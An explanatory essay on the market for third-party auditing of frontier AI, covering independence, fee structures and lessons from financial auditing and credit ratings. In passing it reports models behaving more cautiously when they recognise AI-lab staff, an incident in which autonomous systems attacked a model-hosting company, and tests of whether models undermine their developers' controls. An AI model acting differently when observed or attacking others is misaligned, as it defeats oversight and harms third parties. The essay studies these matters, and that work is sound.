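# Market design in third-party auditing of AI systems: competition among testers, fees and conflicts of interest

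## Who buys AI testing, who sells it and who relies on it

In third-party AI auditing, an outside organisation assesses an AI system, or the practices of the company that develops it, against something fixed beforehand, such as a claim the developer has made or a published standard. Market design is the branch of economics that studies how the rules of a market (who picks the seller, who pays, who gets to see the goods) change what people buy and sell. It is relevant to AI auditing because the developer usually chooses the tester, negotiates the terms and decides how much the tester may see.

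AI testing involves three parties. The *developer* builds the system and pays for the test, or at least agrees to it. The *tester*, which may be a consultancy, specialist company, nonprofit or government institute, examines the system. The *relying party* acts on the tester's report without being able to check it. Examples include a hospital choosing a model, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator, or a citizen who wants to know whether to worry. The buyer of most goods suffers if they are bad, but a developer that buys a sloppy test may suffer very little, at least for a while, because much of the harm falls on relying parties such as the hospital.

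### Evaluation, audit and certification

"Testing" covers several products that are easily confused. A *model evaluation* measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives its users. An *audit* also examines the organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and conduct to establish whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets applicable standards. The paper uses "verification" for the narrower task of confirming one particular claim, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. An audit can include evaluations, verifications, interviews with staff and a review of meeting minutes.

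Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, but much of the danger may lie outside it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the "Hugging Face incident" of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo also argued that many risks depend on the procedures around a model. For instance, testing the finished model cannot show whether the developer's monitoring covers every place where staff run it internally.

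*Certification* is formal confirmation that a product or an organisation meets a named standard, and it usually lasts for a set period. For example, accredited firms certify companies against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The standard does not cover the behaviour of individual models, so a company can hold the certificate while its newest model does something dangerous, and relying parties are mistaken if they treat the certificate as an evaluation.

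### Why the quality of a test is hard to see

Someone who buys a bad AI safety test may never find out that it was bad. Economists call such a product a *credence good*, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it; car repairs and medical advice are the usual examples. A clean report can come from a thorough test of a safe system or from a careless test of a dangerous one whose fault nobody has yet triggered. The worst harms are rare, so years could pass before anyone learns which it was, and by then the system will have changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep altering their models and the software around them.

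Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there is also no standard for what a rigorous audit entails. The tests themselves are unreliable too. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks and changed only who the models thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models answered employees of AI labs more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do. A tester could therefore report in good faith how a model behaves in front of testers, and readers would not know that it might behave differently with other people.

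The conclusion of a report is a poor guide to the work behind it. In May 2026 the nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates the most capable models, published its review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

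METR could find those faults because Anthropic gave it non-public material, which relying parties rarely have. For a later study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. To its credit, METR disclosed this prominently, but the public still has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

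### Independence and the ways of losing it

Relying parties cannot inspect the work, so they judge the tester, above all on *independence*, which is freedom from ties or pressures that give the tester a reason to favour one finding over another. Transluce stated in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither it nor its staff would accept payment from OpenAI for the six-week project, so no fee depends on satisfying OpenAI. Independence comes in degrees, though. OpenAI supplies the project's computing power and workspace, and it must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

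A *conflict of interest* is a tie or incentive that could sway a tester's judgement, whether or not it does. Accenture, the consulting company, evaluates Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic funds this work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture's evaluators have a conflict of interest because a harsh report could strain their employer's commercial relationship with Anthropic.

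A tester is *captured* when it has come to serve the interests of the firm it tests. Concern about capture has grown with the use of *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work inside a developer for a sustained period with access like that of staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and soon find that the people they ought to criticise are almost their friends. An evaluator who then drops a damaging paragraph to spare a colleague has been captured, even if no one paid them to do it. Chiodo nonetheless thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Close contact with staff makes an audit more informative, but it also makes it harder for the auditor to be blunt.

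A *race to the bottom* occurs when testers compete for clients by being cheaper or more lenient, so that standards fall across the market. Suppose two testers each want three months to examine a model and a newcomer offers to do it in three weeks. If the developer accepts the faster offer and customers cannot tell the difference, the other two will propose shorter tests next time. They may prefer the longer test, but either would lose work by insisting on it.

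### The market at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. It calls for four layers of oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones: internal controls over what the models can do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems found (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

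The accord creates no legal duty, although its text leaves room for the signatories' steps to become law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, and the companies agreed to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The headline on Avani Desai's opinion piece *Schellman CEO* (2026) refers to a "giant loophole" in the deal, and the question beneath it is who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule requiring accreditation would presumably bring it customers.

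*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to form their internal monitoring teams and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The White House published these commitments on 3 December, so a company without an auditor had four weeks to find one.

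Anthropic and OpenAI already had testers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR is to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally.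 Its direct funding of Accenture is in tension with that standard. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it would prefer pooled or government money, neither of which exists yet.

OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from that announcement, Transluce, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

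| Tester | What it examines at OpenAI | Form of the work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published | Mowshowitz |
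| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Transluce |

These four jobs differ a good deal. Transluce is checking OpenAI's tests, and METR is looking for misconduct that such tests may have missed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work. All of it is useful, but it does not amount to four audits, as an outsider might assume on hearing that OpenAI "has four independent assessors". None of the four covers the whole company, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

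Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release. Official figures for the size of the market are scarce and broad. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in 2024 that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in Britain and together added about £1 billion to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it, and the estimate covers all kinds of assurance for all kinds of AI, so it is little help in judging how many organisations could examine a frontier model in depth. Probably very few could. Chiodo's rule of thumb is that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, and developers are hiring from the same pool of experts.

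### Why a developer buys a test at all

The law creates limited demand for AI testing, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to hire a tester. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply by disclosing that. The RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows broadly the same model of published frameworks and incident reports. California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required annual third-party audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

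In a few areas, companies have a firmer duty to get outside testing. Since 2023 New York City has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. This duty falls on the employer, even if another company built the tool. In the European Union, developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using qualified external evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they search and find nobody qualified. EU law also requires an officially designated "notified body" to check some high-risk products.

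Customers are a second source of demand. A business that wants to build on a frontier model can hardly investigate the developer on its own, and Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared audit would save each buyer from having to try. They also argue that while buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careless have a competitive advantage because they can make the same claims while spending less on safety work. Economists call this adverse selection, and a credible audit is one remedy. Similarly, some insurers exclude all AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot estimate it, and standardised audit findings would give them a basis for pricing it. Both arguments concern what audits could do once relying parties trust them, so they are less useful for explaining why developers buy testing now.

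Reputation looks like the stronger force in 2026. In September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that promise when it arrived in November. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The researchers and OpenAI may both be right, but a developer that buys testing to improve its reputation gets much of the benefit when it announces the testing, before the tester has found anything.

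Some developers also buy testing to find out whether their model is safe. Staff who have worked on a model for a year share assumptions about it, and they face pressure to sign it off in time for the launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A developer that wants to find such problems has good reason to hire the strictest tester it can, at least if the report stays private. One that wants a certificate to show a customer needs only a tester the customer will accept. Most developers presumably want both, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive shaped a given contract.

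### A proposal for frontier AI audits

In January 2026, before the accord and the embedded pilots, Brundage and colleagues published the fullest account of what a mature market might look like. By "frontier AI auditing" they mean that outsiders with extensive but secure access to a developer's confidential information rigorously check what it says about safety and security, and judge its technology and conduct by whatever standards apply. Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and their conclusions would lapse when the underlying facts changed.

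They favour private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the skill or speed for the work. They acknowledge that a private market creates incentive problems, and they call for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard terms that stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also concede that an audit is worth little without meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply.

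The paper's most practical idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would show a relying party how much an audit has taken on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, which the paper proposes as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a view of risk across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor takes still less on trust, and at AAL-4 it can rule out material deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for both technical and organisational reasons.

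A label of this kind would help with the credence-good problem, because readers could distinguish two reports that both conclude "low risk" if one carried AAL-1 and the other AAL-2. It would also make discussion of the autumn's agreements more precise. On a rough reading, METR's access at Anthropic seems to go beyond AAL-1, while the OpenAI pilots are deep in places but too narrow for the company-wide view that AAL-2 requires. Somebody would have to award the levels and check that auditors had earned them, so the proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

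The paper's authors also have interests in this market. The several dozen contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which now test for OpenAI, as well as people from an AI insurance company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. They wrote as individuals, and a listed author need not endorse every claim. Still, many of the people who understand frontier testing best work for organisations that would grow if developers had to buy more of it.

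## Why a tester paid by the developer may go easy on it

Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in a model a week before its launch. It can report the fault and risk losing the developer as a client, or it can pass the model and keep the work. Most testers would presumably want to report the fault, but one that loses a client each time it does so may not stay in business for long. Economists analyze this choice by comparing what the tester would earn from a false pass with what it would lose.

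### The honest-reporting condition

Let V be the future profit that the tester would lose by displeasing the client. A false pass has a cost too, but only if it comes to light. Let p be the chance that it does, and L the cost of exposure to the tester, which includes damages, lost clients and lost standing. On average, a false pass costs the tester p × L, so reporting the fault pays when

p × L > V.

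If the client brings in $0.5 million of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, V, the value of keeping it, is $2.5 million. If one false pass in ten comes to light, exposure must cost the tester more than $25 million for honesty to be more profitable. If only one in fifty comes to light, which is quite possible because faults can stay hidden for years, exposure must cost more than $125 million. A small tester may not have that much to lose. Exposure can hardly cost a firm worth $10 million more than that amount, so if one false pass in ten comes to light, each costs the firm at most about $1 million on average, well below the $2.5 million it gains by keeping the client.

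This condition assumes, for simplicity, that an honest report is certain to lose the client. If the report raises the chance of losing the client by only 40 percentage points, V falls to $1 million and exposure needs to cost only $10 million. The condition also ignores conscience and timing. The lost fees begin next year, while exposure may come much later, which makes a false pass more tempting. Finally, the condition treats leniency as a single lie, but a real tester can go easy on a client by leaving out a test or choosing a softer adjective, and nobody could later call the report false.

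*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research on financial auditors showing that companies are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report.

Most remedies for paid testing lower V or raise p or L. If a regulator assigns the testers, or a rule forces them to rotate, the developer has less future business to withhold, so V falls. Backchecks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the tester's work, raise p. Legal liability and the threat of losing accreditation raise L.

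### Dependence on a few clients

Financial auditing had this problem long before AI testing did. American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to hire outside auditors, at its own expense, to check its financial reports. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981), the classic analysis of how this affects auditors' independence, locates the danger in the future profits that an auditor expects from a particular client. An auditor that already knows a client's business can do next year's audit for less than a newcomer could. This makes the client valuable to the auditor, so auditors may bid below cost for a first engagement, and a client that knows its value can threaten to leave.

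A large client base, by contrast, discourages leniency. An auditor caught bending its findings for one client may lose its other clients and the profits they bring. Large audit firms have more to lose in this way, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent than small ones.

Suppose a tester has N equally valuable clients and would lose all the others if a false pass for one of them came to light. Then L is (N − 1) × V, and the condition for honest reporting becomes p × (N − 1) > 1. V cancels out, so only the number of clients matters. If one false pass in ten comes to light, the tester needs at least 12 clients to meet the condition. If only half of the other clients would leave, it needs at least 22.

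The market for testing frontier models is fairly small. Six companies signed the White House accord, so a tester that worked for all six would have five other clients to lose. Even if all five left, p would have to exceed one in five for honesty to be more profitable. A tester can also take clients that don't build frontier models, and a consultancy such as Accenture has many. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Accenture should therefore be harder to sway than a small specialist, although it also has other business with Anthropic that it could lose by giving offence.

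The threat of losing other clients may restrain AI testers less than it restrains financial auditors. Companies leave an auditor caught being lenient because its name no longer reassures investors. A developer that only wants an easy pass has no reason of its own to object to a lenient tester, so the threat works only if customers, insurers or regulators stop accepting that tester's reports. Few of them currently have any formal say in which reports count.

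The evidence from financial audit is mixed on whether depending on a client makes auditors lenient. Moore and colleagues call the research on firm size and independence inconclusive, and cite two studies that found no effect of size. They also point out that even when a firm can afford to lose a client, the career of the partner in charge may depend on that account. But Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which auditors reported more conservatively when a client was large relative to the local office, perhaps because a failure involving that client would damage the office most.

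The point about partners probably matters more in AI than the point about firms. However many clients the employer has, an embedded evaluator has only one for the length of the posting, and a good relationship with that client may be the evaluator's main achievement that year.

### Reputation and the fear of lawsuits

Auditors and credit rating agencies (companies that grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it) reply that their reports sell because people trust them, so slanting one puts the whole business at risk, and that investors who lose money can sue. They argue that L is therefore already large enough to keep them honest. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* supports this view with a model in which reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, even though the borrowers pay for them. Some distortion remains in the model because borrowers need not publish ratings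 they dislike.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen counts against this view. Andersen was one of the largest and best-known auditors in the world, so it had as much to lose as any. Yet it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which later had to cut its reported profits by $650 million. Another client, Waste Management, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and American regulators found that Andersen had helped to hide the true figures. Andersen had an internal Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the rules, but according to Moore and colleagues, the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

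Moore and colleagues accept that audit firms want to protect their reputations, but doubt that a distant and uncertain penalty can outweigh the immediate rewards of pleasing a client, especially for individual auditors, who may hope to work for that client one day. They also cite psychological research showing that people facing a sure loss will often risk a larger one to avoid it. For example, a tester might have to choose between reporting honestly, which would lose it $2.5 million for certain, and going easy on the developer, which would carry a one-in-ten risk of losing $30 million. Going easy would cost more on average, at $3 million, but many people would still take the risk.

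The threat of lawsuits can also weaken. A 1995 American law, which the accounting industry supported, generally limited an auditor's liability for a securities fraud to its share of the blame. Before that, an auditor only partly to blame could have to pay for all of the losses. The change may well be fairer, but it lowered L for every auditor in the country.

The best-known theoretical challenge to the reputation argument followed the financial crisis of 2007–08. Before the crisis, rating agencies gave AAA, their top grade, to large quantities of securities backed by risky "subprime" mortgages. They then had to downgrade thousands of securities at once. The agencies said that being deliberately lax would have been too dangerous to their reputations. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested that claim in a formal model. In the model, reputation kept an agency honest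 only if a large enough fraction of its income came from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products became a major source of income, there was always some chance that the agency would be too lax, and an agency with a good enough reputation inflated its ratings every time.

That last result sounds odd, since a good reputation is supposed to keep an agency honest. One possible explanation is that an agency investors already trust gains little more by honestly refusing another high rating, while their trust makes an inflated rating easy to sell. Mathis and colleagues found some empirical support for the model. Other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three main agencies rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years.

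In AI, the closest equivalent to a complex product is the evaluation of a frontier model. A specialist that depends on such evaluations for its income is in the position Mathis and colleagues worried about. A general consultancy, or a nonprofit with other sources of money, is better placed, at least if that money does not come from the same developers. But this is a theoretical result about debt markets, and nobody knows what share of an AI tester's income would need to come from other sources.

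Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that the value of a rating agency's reputation changes with economic conditions, including fee income, the chance of default and competition for skilled analysts. In a boom, fees are high, analysts are hard to keep and few borrowers default, so lax ratings are profitable and hard to notice. AI in late 2026 has at least the first two features, since a lot of money is coming in and developers compete with testers for the same experts.

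### Bias without intent

So far this section has assumed that the tester knows it is lying. Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception and that unconscious bias is far more common. They call the process "moral seduction". People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it, and they sincerely believe that they have been fair. Unconscious bias leaves no incriminating memo, so it is hard to prove in any single audit. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, held hearings in 2000 on auditors who also did consulting work for their clients, lobbyists and the heads of the big firms said that no one had evidence of a single audit tainted by the consulting.

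Small concessions can also lead to larger ones. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor does not object, because doing so would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it in time. By the fourth, the two are covering it up together. An AI tester could make similar concessions over successive models. If it accepted a gap in a developer's monitoring for one model, it would find it awkward to call the same gap unacceptable for the next.

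Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested experimentally whether auditors go easier on a company that hires them. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest American firms five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The client was fictional, and no auditor's fee depended on the answers.

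The difference was modest, and the groups did not differ significantly on a second measure, how favourably they valued the disputed items. Even the auditors "hired" by the company rejected its accounting most of the time. But they had reason to be strict. The cases involved accounting near the limits of acceptable practice, the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", and all the auditors had recently worked at Arthur Andersen, which had just shut down. The effect might therefore be larger in ordinary work.

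A second experiment separated the effect of the role from that of the pay. Members of the public, in groups of four, played the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers also gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. The bonus gave them a reason to drop their client's point of view, but they did not manage to. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

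Some advisers received a flat fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and others could hope for future business from the client. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. With only 56 advisers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but its results make it hard to believe that a flat fee keeps a tester impartial. Even declining payment, as Transluce did at OpenAI, may not fully remove the bias, because working alongside people and answering to them can be enough to create it. The parallel with AI testing is inexact, because these advisers had to argue for one side before giving their private estimates, and nobody asks an AI tester to argue for the developer.

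A larger penalty L therefore deters a tester who is tempted to lie, but has little effect on one who thinks the report is fair. Moore and colleagues are more hopeful about making professionals answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose views they cannot easily guess. For an AI tester, that might be a reviewer from outside the project who reads the evidence before seeing the conclusion.

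### Ratings before and after issuers began to pay

Credit ratings are a rare case of a market where the paying side changed and the old records survive. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), two of the main American agencies, once earned their money from investors. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issue bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

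*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, so that a general change in the economy or in credit standards would not distort the result. Moody's charged issuers throughout this period, while S&P began to do so partway through. Before S&P made the switch, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that had lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a good rating.

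The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Higher ratings may still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same two switches and found that after an agency began to charge issuers, its ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of an agency still paid by investors. Its more optimistic ratings were also associated with higher later profits for the issuers. The proposed explanation is that a contract brings the agency and the issuer closer together, so the issuer reveals more private information. On this view, S&P's ratings rose partly because issuers had given it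 favourable information.

The two findings are partly compatible. Better information could explain why the ratings improved overall, but it less naturally explains an increase confined to the bonds where S&P and the issuer had the most to gain. Probably both better information and leniency played a part. Something similar could happen in AI testing, because an outsider can do little without the developer's private material. But a tester can get that material without being paid, since Transluce has access at OpenAI and takes no fee.

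Later evidence concerns much riskier products. In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) examined whether an agency gave better ratings to the issuers that brought it the most business. They studied securities made by pooling mortgages or other loans and selling claims on the pool in slices, some safer than others. Their main sample contained 1,404 pairings of a deal with an agency between 1999 and 2011. They combined the ratings of a deal's slices into a single number using the extra interest that investors typically demanded at each grade, so a lower number meant better ratings.

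Efing and Hau compared agencies that rated the same issuer's deals but received different amounts of its business. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch, the third large agency. They controlled for the quality of the loans and for safeguards such as insurance. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared business went with a deal rating 41% better than average. For a typical deal, that reduced the implied extra interest from about 0.10 to 0.06 percentage points.

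The loans in deals from S&P's biggest clients were no better than average. After nine months, an average of 1.9% of the debt underlying those deals was seriously overdue, against 1.6% across all the deals S&P rated. The favours were larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004–06, as the reputation models would predict. Efing and Hau also quote the US Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P, which described a 2004 memorandum giving client-relationship staff a role in discussing the rating criteria.

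These results show only how favourably agencies rated large clients relative to small ones. Small clients' ratings may also have been inflated, which this method would not detect. Cause and effect could also run partly the other way, because an issuer may send more business to agencies that already rate it generously. That would be a form of rating shopping, which also lowers standards but does not require an agency to change its judgement for any client.

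Frontier AI testing is still uncomfortably similar to credit rating. Efing and Hau attribute part of the pressure on rating agencies to a concentrated market, in which a few issuers dealt repeatedly with the same agencies, and to products that outsiders found hard to assess. Frontier testing has both features. But by 2008 at least 44 SEC rules used credit ratings, which gave a good grade legal and financial value. Few laws attach comparable benefits to a clean AI test, so for now developers have less reason to press for one. That would change if governments or insurers began to rely on the reports.

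Changing who pays does not remove every conflict. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which ratings shifted to suit the positions of the investors who paid for them, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced the effect. The payer may also influence what a report covers. In a theoretical model, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, find that investors pay for ratings that reveal as much as possible about a firm's underlying condition, while ratings the firm buys also reflect how hard its insiders are working, which gives the insiders a reason to work harder. An AI customer and an AI developer might likewise commission different tests even if both wanted honest answers.

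### Evidence from AI testing

It is unclear whether anyone has measured leniency among paid AI testers. The case for expecting it comes from other industries and individual examples. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Outsider Oversight* that a company that controls publication can distort even a hired consultant's work. They cite conflicting accounts of an audit that the consultancy ORCAA did for HireVue, a maker of hiring software. The example shows how a company can use an audit for publicity, but it cannot show whether ORCAA's findings would have been harsher if someone else had paid.

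Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, describe auditors chosen by the company under audit as "lenient for re-selection". This is an assumption taken from the general literature on auditing rather than a finding about AI, and they state that they did not directly measure how well any auditing regime works. Some examples point the other way. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence while relying on Anthropic for access, though one blunt review is little evidence about the rest of the market.

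To properly measure whether being paid by the developer makes testers more lenient, researchers could plant known faults in several models, give the models to testers at random, and have the developer pay some testers and an independent fund pay the others. Economists have run a comparable experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It would be harder with frontier AI, because so few organisations can test these models in depth that a study might not have enough testers to produce a result.

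## How fees and side business shape the work

A developer can pay a tester by the job, by the hour, by the year or by the result, though some testers refuse developers' money. Each arrangement rewards something different, but none rewards accuracy directly, because payment is due before anyone can tell whether the report was right. Testers publish their payment policies more often than their contracts, so outsiders tend to know more about which fees a tester refuses than about what it charges.

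### What each kind of fee rewards

Under a *fixed price*, the tester receives a set sum for an agreed piece of work and keeps whatever it does not spend. Suppose a developer pays $300,000 for a test that should take 16 staff-weeks at $15,000 each, leaving the tester a profit of $60,000. In the final week the model does something strange, and finding out why would take four more staff-weeks. That would use up the whole profit, so the tester has a reason to mention the behaviour in one sentence of the report and not investigate further. A fixed price rewards speed, which does the most damage when a test has just turned up something unexpected. The developer can reduce the problem by setting aside money for follow-up work, ideally money the tester can spend without asking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the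 evaluators have too few resources.

A tester on *time and materials* charges for its staff's hours and for costs such as computing. It can pursue the strange behaviour for another four weeks and earn more. It can also pad the job with tests it expects to be uninformative, and the developer may not notice. Relying parties should probably prefer some padding to a test that stops early. But the developer usually has to approve extra hours, so it can end an investigation just as the results start to look bad and describe this as controlling costs.

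SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tests for Anthropic, asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. Its public reports disclose whether it received funding. Charging only for costs leaves little profit, so a tester has less reason to rush the work or pad it. But those costs include salaries, and losing the contracts would still hurt an organisation that relies on them to pay its staff.

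Under a *retainer* or subscription, the developer pays a regular sum for continuing work. This suits AI better than one-off jobs because test results soon go out of date. Companies can already buy repeat testing. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines the accountants' usual examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, including quarterly retests.

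Ongoing work gives testers an incentive to seek renewal. If the developer can cancel at a month's notice, the tester risks losing the client with every report. Under a fixed two-year term, the tester can speak freely for most of the period but may become more careful as the end approaches. The cancellation terms therefore matter more than the announced amount. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but that expectation does not by itself prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement early.

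A *contingent fee* depends on what the tester finds. If a developer promises a bonus B for a pass, the tester gives up that bonus by reporting a fault, as well as any future business, so the honest-reporting condition becomes

p × L > V + B.

V is zero for a tester that never expects to work for the developer again. Even then, if one false pass in ten comes to light, a $100,000 bonus would make a false pass profitable unless exposure cost the tester more than $1 million.

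Testers' published policies rule out fees that depend on a test's results. SecureBio never accepts such funding, and Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) contains the same rule. So does AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

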